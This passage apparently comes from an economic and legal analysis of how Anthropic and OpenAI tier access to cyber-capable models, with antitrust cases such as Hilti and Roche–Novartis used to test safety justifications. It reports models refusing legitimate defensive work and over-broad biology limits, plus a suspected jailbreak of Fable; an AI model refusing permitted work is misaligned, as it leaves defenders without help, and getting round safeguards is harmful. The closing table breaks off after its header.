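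Besanson also assumes that rivals can see how good their service is before they decide whether to enter. At launch, Anthropic's limit broke that assumption, which made foreclosure more attractive. A developer who doesn't notice weaker answers has no reason to leave, so the supplier can hold a rival back while still charging it full price for access. After the reversal, developers could see which requests Fable had refused and take that work to another company's model.

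## OpenAI's verified access and government-approved customers

OpenAI also restricts its models' hacking abilities, but from the start it has relied on checking who its users are. It launched its Trusted Access for Cyber program on February 5, 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The launch post, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), points out that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" doesn't reveal what the user intends. OpenAI therefore offered to lift some blocks for people who proved their identity.

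Individuals verified their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed, according to Willison (2026). Companies applied through an OpenAI account representative, as SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) describes. Researchers who needed even fewer restrictions could ask to join an invitation-only program. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for defenders.

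### GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber

On April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI added higher access tiers and a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the model as a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests. GPT-5.4-Cyber could also examine compiled programs for flaws, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 still refused to do in September. OpenAI first gave access to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

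OpenAI planned to expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic was admitting only about 40 organizations to Mythos Preview. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*). The comparison makes OpenAI look more open than it was, because most of those thousands would get fewer refusals from ordinary models rather than access to GPT-5.4-Cyber.

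In May, OpenAI described three levels of access to its next model, GPT-5.5. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The default model refused to write an exploit for the flaw. A verified user got a working exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but the model would not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the live site and tried it on a test server.

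Only vetted defenders of critical infrastructure could use the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios's *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who said the model was roughly as capable as Mythos. OpenAI said it had trained the preview mainly to refuse fewer requests, not to be much better at hacking than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

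By August, many defenders were running into frequent refusals from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI divided its program, now called Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and Red.

OpenAI restricts hacking with classifiers and by training the model to refuse. Blue removed the classifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model at the time. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained to refuse less and to do certain hacking tasks better.

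OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test using advanced requests, such as getting around a login system. Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent. Removing the classifiers made almost no difference because the model still refused nearly all of these requests. OpenAI intended Blue for more routine work, such as analyzing malware, which this test did not measure. The company gave no figures for how many people or organizations had either tier.

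By early December, OpenAI offered these levels of access:

| Level | Who can apply | What they must prove | What OpenAI unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no application needed | nothing | secure code review and repair |
| Daybreak Blue | individuals and organizations | identity and a defensive purpose | fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models |
| Daybreak Red | organizations | a need for advanced work, with stronger verification | fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra as well, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
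| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organizations | a further approval for this model | the newest special model |

Individuals must be at least 18, protect their account with a physical security key and have a paid ChatGPT plan. They can lose access if their plan or security settings stop qualifying, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. The security key makes sense because anyone who stole a verified account would gain its abilities. The paid plan is harder to justify on safety grounds, because OpenAI already has the person's ID and Grok's paywall showed that payment proves little. It looks like an ordinary commercial condition, though a small one if the $20-a-month Plus plan qualifies.

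According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organizations go through a business identity check and a suitability review. For Red, they must also require staff to sign in through a central company system. OpenAI limits Red to business and enterprise organizations but doesn't specify which contract they need, and it warns that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

Even with Red, users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and OpenAI can still refuse requests it considers risky.

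### What Red customers pay for

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists the model at $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, puts the Blue tier's output price at $30 and interprets the difference as a premium on offensive ability. OpenAI built Cyber on Sol, so the two models probably cost about the same per token to run. But OpenAI also has to recover the cost of extra training, vetting and monitoring from a small number of customers.

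Red customers seem to be paying the premium largely for permission, much as VeriSign's customers did, since GPT-5.6-Cyber is not clearly better at hacking than Sol. In OpenAI's tests, its clearest advantage was that it refused far less often. It was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but worse on a harder exploit test with the standard limit on attempts and on a test of finding and reporting flaws.

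This looks more like price discrimination than Anthropic's equal prices for Fable and Mythos do. But Red customers also get fewer refusals on Astra, a stronger model whose output costs $50, and OpenAI's guide mentions no surcharge for that, so an approved organization can apparently avoid the premium by choosing Astra.

OpenAI also invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organizations to apply for subsidized access (OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*). Like the discount for a confirmed volunteer in the earlier example, the subsidy could give access to defenders who can't afford a high price. OpenAI does not promise funding to every eligible applicant.

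### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, Astra took control of a computer through a flaw in a well-protected browser after the browser opened a single file. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

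When OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, it restricted the model's hacking abilities, gave selected organizations early access and priced it above Sol. Only the restriction on hacking had a clear safety reason. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch version would review and repair code but refuse to write exploits, even to demonstrate a flaw. Fortune (2026) reported that the small group of testers with full access included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI declined to name.

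OpenAI expected these safeguards to hinder defenders more than it ultimately intended, and said it would loosen them through Daybreak "in the coming weeks". Three months later, only Red organizations had fewer refusals on Astra. OpenAI said it was working on extending access to Blue users, who still had the standard safeguards.

Restricting early access affected people who had no interest in hacking. On launch day, only a limited set of Daybreak organizations could use Astra, even for ordinary tasks such as making a spreadsheet, while subscribers and API developers had to wait (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Customers on the Pro plan, who pay $100 or $200 a month and were used to getting new models first, complained loudly.

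Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized within hours for a "messy" rollout. He said he hoped subscribers would have Astra by the weekend but could not promise it, according to *GPT-6 Astra上线首日翻车*, a report by 鲍 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He also said OpenAI was doing everything it could to speed things up, but in the remarks quoted there he did not explain why Daybreak customers came first. OpenAI compensated subscribers by resetting their usage limits (Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*).

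*OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported that access widened to Business and Pro customers on September 4, with Plus customers to follow. Apart from the testers with full access, the early customers apparently had the same restricted version that Pro subscribers got a day later, so the delay did little to separate safe users from dangerous ones. A short trial with a few organizations can still reveal problems before millions of people use a model. The one-day head start was of little use to anyone, but it may have reflected limited computing capacity or a wish to favor important customers.

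OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, the same as Anthropic charged for Fable 5.1. ChatGPT subscribers could use Astra within their existing limits. OpenAI gave no safety reason for the price, or for reserving a version called Astra Pro for its more expensive plans. API customers could also pay twice the price for up to twice the speed, much as impatient customers pay more to get information sooner. OpenAI sold these as the ordinary product versions they are.

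### The government's limits in June

Three months before Astra's launch, the US government intervened in who could use new models from both companies. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The threshold for which models it covers is classified, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defense research institute.

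Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Lutnick issued an export control directive ordering the company to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because complying any other way would have been difficult.

The government cited national security and a suspected jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) as reasons for its order. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. He found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes Stamos as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry"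 saw a factual basis for the order.

On June 26, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. There were about 20, and OpenAI did not name them. The company had judged Sol below its Critical threshold, but it agreed to the government's request because the model might still pose unforeseen risks. It objected to making such a process "the long-term default" and expected to widen access within weeks.

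Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government would let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick credited the company with "significant progress" on the government's concerns. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until July. By August 10, OpenAI was running Sol as a general-purpose model, with restrictions mainly on its hacking abilities.

Restoring Mythos, the less restricted model, first was understandable because Anthropic had vetted the organizations using it. Anyone could buy Fable, so a way around its safeguards could have helped any attacker.

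### Commercial and political motives

The June limits cost both companies sales, so they are hard to explain as a way to make money. OpenAI could no longer choose early customers simply because they paid well, but if it proposed names for the government to approve, it could still have favored its best customers. RUSI points out that being a trusted partner of the US government can be commercially valuable, particularly for winning public contracts. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to stay on good terms with the government.

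The government had political reasons to treat Anthropic harshly. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. David Sacks, an investor who co-led Trump's council of technology advisers, blamed Amodei for alarming officials about Mythos but conceded there was "some truth" in the warning. RUSI reports that Trump later met technology executives at the G7 summit and then dropped the claim that Anthropic was a national security threat.

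OpenAI's treatment two weeks later is evidence that the government was not simply punishing Anthropic. OpenAI was treated less harshly. It delayed a release, while Anthropic had to withdraw products already on sale, but the timing of the two launches may explain the difference. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote an AI bill, objected that officials were deciding "company by company" without any law, process or oversight. Without published criteria, an outsider could not tell whether a customer had been rejected as a security risk or for political reasons.

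Nationality was also a poor guide to risk. The directive shut out a British hospital trying to protect its network but not an American criminal. The government probably used it because it was acting under export controls, which concern foreign access, rather than because foreigners were the main danger. RUSI warns that such orders may push other countries toward openly available Chinese models, whose developers can't withdraw copies already downloaded.

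Trump had suggested that the United States might own part of the leading AI companies. Like the government's share of Nvidia's chip revenue, a stake would also give the government a financial reason to approve sales, and perhaps to favor the companies it partly owned.

RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, which gives regulators published legal powers to demand access to a model and evaluate it. Published rules could also settle which customers should get a dangerous ability, which those powers would not do. Such rules would make it easier to challenge a political decision by an official or a commercial decision by a company.

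### How access affects competition between security firms

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described organizations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Axios argued that selective access let AI companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from attackers. Fortune reported that OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new revenue chief.

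Suppose two firms sell security audits that each cost $80,000 to carry out, and competition keeps the price near that. A restricted model reduces the cost to $50,000, including $1,000 for tokens. If only one firm has the model, it can charge slightly less than $80,000, win every client and make almost $30,000 per audit. If both have it, competition pushes the price toward $50,000 and the clients get the savings.

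The AI company earns $1,000 per audit either way, so it gains nothing directly by excluding a firm at that price. The approved firm benefits, which helps explain the lobbying. An AI company could take some of that benefit by raising the token price or by favoring applicants that buy its other products. OpenAI's rule that a purchase does not guarantee access addresses the second possibility, but outsiders cannot see how OpenAI weighs applications.

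OpenAI also competes with some applicants. Its Codex Security service searches customers' code for flaws and proposes repairs, as several security vendors' products do. So far, it has admitted many potential rivals. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler among the program's first participants, alongside large banks. The security firms Semgrep and Socket received some of the first credits. This is evidence that OpenAI is not shutting out rivals, though the companies admitted are mostly established ones.

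A security firm needs more than Daybreak access to build the model into a product. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal work and forbids customers from reselling it or passing outsiders' requests through it. These limits have a good safety reason, since a reseller could let in people OpenAI hasn't checked. But they also prevent resale that would undermine a higher price for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

Firms that serve outside clients can apply to a separate partner program. *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) reports that approved providers can use the models in managed services, meaning security work they do for other companies. OpenAI therefore decides separately which firms may use its models to defend themselves and which may sell that protection to others.

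OpenAI answered in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria and increasingly automated checks. If every legitimate security firm could qualify, none would need to lobby for access, and competing firms would pass the benefit on to their clients. The argument is strongest for Blue, because an individual can apply online without knowing anyone at OpenAI.

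But some of OpenAI's criteria still require judgment. It considers an applicant's identity, risk, intended use and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large vendor can demonstrate more easily than a new one. Daybreak is not available in every region. If verification fails, OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it.

Broad access also excludes the strongest abilities. A freelance security tester who passes every check open to individuals gets fewer refusals only on models such as GPT-6 Sol, while a competitor with Red access gets fewer refusals on Astra. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI has made occasional exceptions.

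## How courts and regulators have judged safety as a reason to restrict

A security firm that Anthropic or OpenAI denied access could complain to a competition authority, and the AI company would reply that it restricts access for safety. Companies in other industries have made the same defense. Its success has depended more on who had to prove the danger and who was responsible for dealing with it than on how serious the danger was.

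### Hilti and the rival nails

A nail gun uses a small exploding cartridge to drive a nail into a wall or beam. Hilti, the largest European maker, had patents on the plastic strips that held the cartridges for its guns. Two British firms, Eurofix and Bauco, made nails that fitted those guns, but their customers still needed Hilti's strips.

According to the Court of First Instance's judgment in *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), Hilti responded by supplying strips to some customers only if they also bought its nails, and by reducing discounts for those who bought nails elsewhere. It also got a Dutch distributor to stop supplying Eurofix and refused to honor guarantees on guns that customers had used with rival nails.

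In 1987 the European Commission fined Hilti 6 million ECU (the euro's predecessor) for abusing a dominant position, which Article 102 of the EU's treaty now forbids. The Commission had to prove that Hilti was dominant, and it did so with a market share figure of 70 to 80 percent that Hilti had supplied. Hilti later called the figure unsound but offered no other. It also admitted most of the conduct, so it relied heavily on arguing that its rivals' nails were unsafe.

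Hilti submitted laboratory reports on corrosion and brittleness, a survey of fastening problems at English tool-hire firms, and legal opinions on a manufacturer's duty of care. The Commission answered with evidence of how Hilti had behaved while it supposedly believed the nails were dangerous:

- It never complained to the British authorities about the nails or about how its rivals advertised them.
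- It never contacted either rival about safety.
- It told its sales staff not to put criticisms of the nails' safety in writing.
- It didn't give users the basic warnings that, according to its own legal expert, a reasonable manufacturer would have given.

The court relied mainly on the first point. Hilti said it had not gone to the authorities because doing so would have hurt its rivals more than its own measures did. The court replied that if the authorities had banned the nails, the rivals would have lost nothing they had a right to, and that if the authorities had refused, Hilti would have found it very hard to repeat its claims. Asking an independent official is risky mainly for a company that uses safety as a pretext, because the official may reject the claim.

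The court also ruled more broadly that, because Britain had laws against dangerous products and officials to enforce them, it was not for a dominant company to eliminate products that, "rightly or wrongly, it regards as dangerous". The court therefore never decided whether the nails were dangerous, and even a sincere belief that they were would not have excused Hilti. The company appealed to the Court of Justice in February 1992 and lost two years later. The fine may not have hurt it much, since someone had predicted in an internal message that the damage from any fine would be small compared with the value of the market.

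### Avastin and Lucentis in Italy

The American company Genentech developed both Avastin, a cancer drug, and Lucentis, a treatment for the eye disease age-related macular degeneration. Outside the United States, Roche sells Avastin and Novartis sells Lucentis. Doctors noticed that Avastin also improved the sight of cancer patients who had the eye disease. Hospitals began dividing vials of Avastin into small doses for injection into the eye, an off-label use because regulators had approved the drug only for cancer.

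The Italian Competition Authority's *Pharmaceuticals and Antitrust* (2014) reports that an injection of Lucentis cost €900 in Italy, down from €1,700, while an injection of Avastin cost at most €81. As with the denture plastic, buyers had found a cheap substitute for an expensive product.

Although Roche sold Avastin, both it and Novartis made more money when doctors chose Lucentis. Roche owned Genentech, which earned royalties on Lucentis, and Novartis held more than 30 percent of Roche.

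In February 2014 the Italian authority fined Roche €90.5 million and Novartis €92 million. It concluded that they had colluded since 2011 to present Avastin as more dangerous than Lucentis, and that this had cost the Italian health service an estimated €45 million in 2012 alone. The authority used Article 101, which forbids agreements that restrict competition, so it didn't have to prove that either company was dominant.

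The companies appealed, and Italy's Council of State asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, how to interpret the law. The court's *The agreement between the pharmaceutical groups Roche and Novartis designed to reduce* (2018) summarizes the answer. Two companies restrict competition "by object" if they agree to spread misleading information about one product's side effects, amid scientific uncertainty, to reduce its competition with the other. An authority can then condemn the agreement without proving its effects on prices or sales.

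The court defined misleading information as information that the companies intended to confuse the European regulators and to heighten the public's perception of the risks. Accurate but carefully selected facts could apparently meet this definition. EU law exempts some agreements that bring wider benefits, but only if each restriction is indispensable. The court said that spreading misleading information could never be indispensable.

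The Council of State made the fines final in July 2019. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Italian Competition Law Newsletter* (2019), once the authority had assembled several pieces of evidence, the burden of proof shifted to the companies, which had to offer a lawful explanation for their conduct. They said Novartis was defending its sales of Lucentis, while Roche wanted to protect Avastin's reputation and avoid liability for an unapproved use.

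The judges might have accepted either explanation from a company acting alone. But they thought it significant that Roche had agreed with a competitor, Novartis, on what to say about a drug that only Roche sold, when Roche could have warned doctors without Novartis's help.

### The French case

In September 2020 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined the same companies €444 million, of which Novartis owed €385 million. The price gap had been even wider in France, where an injection of Lucentis cost €1,161 at its launch and one of Avastin cost €30 to €40, according to the authority's *Treatment for AMD* (2020). The authority treated Novartis, Roche and Genentech as jointly dominant because of their licenses and shareholdings, and accused them of abusing that position.

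Much of its evidence concerned Novartis's omissions. The company publicized a change the European Medicines Agency had made to Avastin's official safety information, without mentioning that the agency had made the same change for Lucentis. It also cited results from comparative trials out of context and omitted the trials' general conclusions.

Roche took 16 months to supply samples for GEFAL, a publicly funded French trial of the two drugs. In 2013 the trial found them equally effective, with no identifiable difference in safety. Like Hilti, Roche seemed reluctant to let an independent party check the danger.

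The Paris Court of Appeal annulled the fines in February 2023 for two main reasons. First, it reasoned that Avastin could no longer compete with Lucentis after the end of 2011, when a French law banned off-label prescriptions wherever a suitable approved drug existed. According to VBB's *French Supreme Court Reinstates €444 Million Fines on Novartis, Roche and Genentech* (2025), the law followed a scandal over another drug that had caused serious harm when used off-label. Second, the court found that freedom of expression protected the companies' statements because they had a sufficient factual basis, were measured in tone and contributed to a public debate.

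France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, disagreed in its *Arrêt du 25 juin 2025* (2025). It accepted that the 2011 law prevented doctors from prescribing Avastin for the eye disease. But it held that the appeal court should have considered whether Avastin remained a potential competitor, partly because a December 2012 law let regulators recommend an off-label drug to save public money. It also held that the appeal court should have judged Roche's delay by the harm it could have done at the time, regardless of any later change in the law.

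The ruling on Novartis's motive matters most for safety claims. EU rules make the holder of a drug's authorization responsible for reporting and communicating its risks, and Novartis did not hold Avastin's. The appeal court had considered Novartis's commercial motive irrelevant. The Cour de cassation said the appeal court should have asked whether Novartis, which had no duty to warn anyone about Avastin, was trying to stop doctors from using it.

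A competition authority must prove more than an anticompetitive motive. It must show that the conduct was capable of excluding competitors and that it relied on something other than a better product, a lower price or another form of competition on the merits. Misleading a regulator can count as such conduct.

The judgment left open whether the companies broke the law and sent the main questions back to the Paris Court of Appeal, where different judges will hear them. Novartis' *Q2 2026 interim financial report* (2026) listed no ruling in the case among the company's significant legal developments up to July 20, 2026.

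### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a company has to justify its security measures from the start. The Act applies to platform companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", mainly because of their large size. As a gatekeeper, Apple must let people install iPhone apps from outside its App Store and give rival devices and services access to the same iPhone features that its own use. It may take measures to protect the phone's integrity if they are strictly necessary, proportionate and "duly justified by the gatekeeper".

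Apple could probably justify scanning outside apps for malicious code, but not banning all of them because a few are malicious. Apple loses the exception if it can't explain why a milder measure would fail, even if the danger is real. The Commission does not have to show that Apple invented the danger or wanted to harm a competitor.

In March 2025 the European Commission specified how Apple must open nine iPhone connectivity features to other companies' products, such as smartwatches and headphones. Apple objected that the demands would expose sensitive data, including the contents of users' notifications, and challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

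The next month the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store. The case concerned marketing more than security, but Apple again had to justify its restrictions, and the Commission found that it had failed to show they were objectively necessary and proportionate. Apple appealed against that decision too.

A strict test may lead a company to withhold a feature from everyone. In the EU in 2024, Apple held back a feature for controlling an iPhone from a Mac, saying it couldn't meet the Act's requirements without putting users' security at risk. An AI company required to open its best model could likewise choose not to sell that model in Europe.

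Apple's security argument did better in the United States. The game developer Epic Games sued Apple in 2020 over its ban on rival iPhone app stores. In 2023 a federal appeals court accepted security and privacy as legitimate reasons for Apple's control. Epic then had to prove that a less restrictive system would work about as well, and it failed. In Europe, where Apple was defending similar restrictions, doubts about the alternatives count against Apple instead.

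### Agreements between engineers

Epic's case concerned one company's rules for its own platform. American courts are much less receptive to safety justifications when competitors agree on a restriction. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered the Society's ethics rule against engineers discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The Society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

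The government had to prove that the engineers had agreed on the rule and that it suppressed price competition, which was plain from the rule's wording. The Society could not then win by proving that competition was dangerous. The Court wrote that "the statutory policy precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". As in *Hilti*, the safety argument failed without any judge deciding that it was false. The trial court had made no finding on whether buildings would become less safe, and the Supreme Court did not need one.

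The Court left room for professional rules that regulate competition or help it work. AI companies could probably agree on a common way to test whether a model can write exploits, because that would help customers compare models. But if they agreed to charge the same premium for that ability, they could hardly justify the price by citing the danger.

A company that decides alone what to sell faces a different American rule, the ban on monopolization. The challenger must prove that the company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by excluding rivals, rather than by selling something better. Courts are reluctant to second-guess product design, and a company can usually choose whom it deals with.

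If one AI company withholds a dangerous ability while another sells it, attackers can use the other company's model. An agreement between the companies to withhold it would protect the public better, but it would carry more legal risk than the tiers each company now sets on its own.

### What these laws could do about AI tiers

Charging customers different prices is rarely illegal in itself. The main American statute on price discrimination, the Robinson-Patman Act, covers goods, not services such as access to a model. Under EU law, a dominant company can break the rules if it treats similar business customers differently and this puts some at a competitive disadvantage. A security firm denied access to Mythos while its competitor had it might complain on that basis, but it would first have to show that Anthropic was dominant.

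| Law | What the challenger must prove | What the company must prove | Main obstacle for AI tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on abuse of dominance | dominance, and conduct capable of excluding rivals by improper means | an objective reason for the conduct | proof of dominance |
| EU ban on restrictive agreements | an agreement that restricts competition by its object or effect | wider benefits that require the restriction | each company sets its own tiers |
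| EU Digital Markets Act | that a designated gatekeeper has not met a duty | that its security measures are strictly necessary and proportionate | no separate category for AI models |
| US ban on restrictive agreements | an agreement that harms competition | a benefit to competition | each company sets its own tiers |
| US ban on monopolization | monopoly power and exclusionary conduct | a legitimate business reason | proof of monopoly power |

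Proving market power is the biggest obstacle. Hilti had 70 to 80 percent of its market, whereas Besanson estimated Anthropic's spring 2026 share of business access to language models at 32 percent. The French theory of joint dominance would also be hard to apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, because they compete on price and regularly overtake each other.

An authority could try to define a narrower market, as in Hilti's case, where the market was nails for Hilti's own guns rather than fastenings in general. It might argue that security firms need a model that can find flaws widely available models can't, and that only one or two companies sell one. Anthropic's policy of withholding that ability from Fable would support this argument. But the market might not last long enough to matter if a rival matched the model a few months later.

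The Digital Markets Act would avoid some of this difficulty because it applies to designated gatekeepers, without requiring proof of dominance in each case. Its list of services includes virtual assistants, operating systems and cloud computing, so the Act could cover a model that a gatekeeper builds into one of those. A company that mainly sells API access to a model fits the list less well. The Act gives gatekeepers specific duties, but none requires them to sell every customer their least restricted model.

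### Whose danger is it?

In *Hilti* and the French case, the judges were most suspicious of a company that acted on the supposed dangers of another company's product. Hilti was not responsible for Eurofix's nails, and Novartis was not responsible for reporting Avastin's risks. A company that removes a dangerous function from its own product is in a much better position, because it may be liable for the harm and knows the product best.

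On this view, an AI company could fairly easily defend limits on hacking and biology, because the harm would come directly from what its own model did for an attacker. Anthropic's limit on helping to build rival models is harder to defend, because part of its stated reason is that other companies' models may lack safeguards. Anthropic could reply that it is only deciding what its own model will do, and that Hilti went much further by refusing to sell cartridges separately and dropping guarantees. A court would then probably ask whether the limit kept out careful competitors as well as careless ones.

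The rule in *Hilti* also depended on the company having an authority to go to. British officials could test a nail and ban it. The US government's voluntary examinations of new AI models don't determine whether a competitor should have access to them. An AI company therefore has a better excuse than Hilti had for deciding by itself, though the excuse would weaken if officials offered to check its tiers and the company declined.

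A restriction is even easier to defend when a government orders it. The French courts accepted that the 2011 law stopped doctors from prescribing Avastin, even though the law helped the more expensive drug. OpenAI could defend limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers by pointing to the Trump administration's request. But a company that misled officials to obtain such a restriction could still face a case like the one against Novartis and Roche. The Autorité de la concurrence accused them of influencing the health ministry's July 2012 decision to prohibit off-label use of Avastin.

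These cases also moved slowly. Eurofix complained in October 1982, Hilti gave its first temporary promise to stop in August 1985, and the court ruled in December 1991. The French case concerns conduct that ended in 2013. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months. By the time a court ruled on one version's restrictions, the start-up that complained might have gone out of business, and Anthropic would probably have stopped selling that version.

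## Signs that separate a safety tier from a commercial version

Eurofix waited more than nine years for a court to rule on Hilti's conduct. Judging an AI company's tiers while the models are still on sale requires evidence that can be collected faster. The seven cases in software, chips and AI suggest seven tests. An innocent seller can fail any of them, and none can show what executives were thinking, but together they rule out some explanations.

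### Does the limit follow the hazard?

A company that cares about safety should withhold dangerous functions, while one that cares only about revenue should withhold functions that some buyers will pay extra for. Hacking functions are largely both, so an investigator learns most from functions that are only one or the other. For example, if a company put faster answers or better spreadsheets behind its safety check, the check would probably be there for commercial reasons, because those features are valuable but hardly dangerous.

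The investigator needs data on both hazard and value. For hazard, Toh and Jain would put more weight on tests of dangerous abilities, such as how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon, than on general test scores or the amount of training compute. They would also consider how independently a system acts. A system that works for long periods with authority over outside actions would tend to go in the top tier, even if its test scores alone would not put it there.

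To estimate the function's value, the investigator could ask a few dozen customers, both professionals and ordinary users, what they would pay with and without it. Their answers might show whether removing the function meets McAfee's condition for profit, but not how much the company earns from removing it.

An honest company can fail this test because its classifier is crude. Fable 5's biology limits covered far more than the hazard because Anthropic wanted to release the model sooner. Repeating the test after a few months helps, since a company that withheld too much by accident should have narrowed the limit by then.

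### Money, credentials and the price gap

An investigator could test whether money alone lifts a limit by submitting two applications, one from a wealthy customer with no credentials and one from a qualified defender with little money. A safety tier should reject the first and seriously consider the second. X's paywall and Microsoft's licenses would have done the reverse.

The share of applicants rejected matters because a commercial seller could add an identity check that everybody passes. A tier that seems to fail a test like this may still serve safety if the company sells the dangerous ability inside a safer product, as Anthropic does with Claude Security. An auditor could check whether attackers can use such a product for other purposes.

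The next test compares the extra price with the extra cost of checking and serving approved users. GPT-5.6 Cyber's output costs $45 more per million tokens than Sol's. If the additional training, vetting and monitoring cost OpenAI $10 million a year, selling 100 billion output tokens in that year would bring in $4.5 million from the premium, less than half the added cost. Selling a trillion would bring in $45 million, more than four times the added cost. OpenAI publishes neither its added costs nor the number of tokens it sells, so an outsider can't tell whether a high price reflects market power or a small number of customers sharing a large fixed cost.

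### Competitors, disclosure and mistakes

A company that admits banks but keeps out rival security firms may be protecting its own products. The best evidence would be a record of every applicant, showing the decision, the waiting time and whether the applicant competes with the company. Suppose the company approves 80 percent of hospitals within ten days but only 25 percent of competing start-ups, and takes two months to do it. The start-ups might have weaker security or shorter track records, so an investigator should compare them with young firms of similar size that don't compete with the company.

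Whether small competitors get access is better evidence of a tier's purpose than whether large ones do. Besanson notes that Project Glasswing included Google and Microsoft, but both could look after themselves, and excluding them would have caused an outcry.

Disclosure is easier to check. The company should announce the limit, tell users when it affects them, and measure how often it blocks harmless requests. To measure this, outside specialists could judge a random sample of requests, including ones the classifier allowed. They would need separate results for each profession. Anthropic has reported large falls in interventions, but a company can reduce interventions by letting more attacks through, so the investigator needs to know both how often the classifier blocks harmless requests and how often it allows harmful ones. A seller may have a good reason to keep secret some details that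 would help attackers, but that doesn't justify hiding the whole limit.

### When the limit ends and who bears the loss

A restriction is suspicious if it remains after the danger that justified it has fallen. The investigator needs dated evidence of when the danger fell (for instance, when other companies released models with the same ability), when the seller lifted the restriction, and when it stopped charging extra. The premium for strong encryption lasted about fifteen years longer than the export rules, so somebody who watched only the restriction would have missed most of the problem. The innocent explanation for a lasting restriction is that the danger can grow as well as shrink, as it did when Fable 5.1 turned out to be better at hacking than Fable 5.

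The best evidence that a company is sincere about a safety limit is that it keeps the limit despite losing money on it. This is hard to observe because it requires internal forecasts of revenue with and without the limit, preferably made before anyone questioned the company's motives. Even a loss isn't conclusive, since the company may expect to recover the money through publicity, government contracts or lower computing costs, or the law may require the limit. If the limit is profitable, that isn't evidence for or against the company's sincerity.

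### The tests applied to the seven cases

In the table, "yes" favors the safety explanation. Nvidia has two rows because it restricted gaming cards and export chips for different reasons.

| Restriction | Follows the hazard | Money alone can't lift it | No excess premium | Admits competitors | Discloses limit and mistakes | Ends with the danger or rule | Seller keeps it at a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
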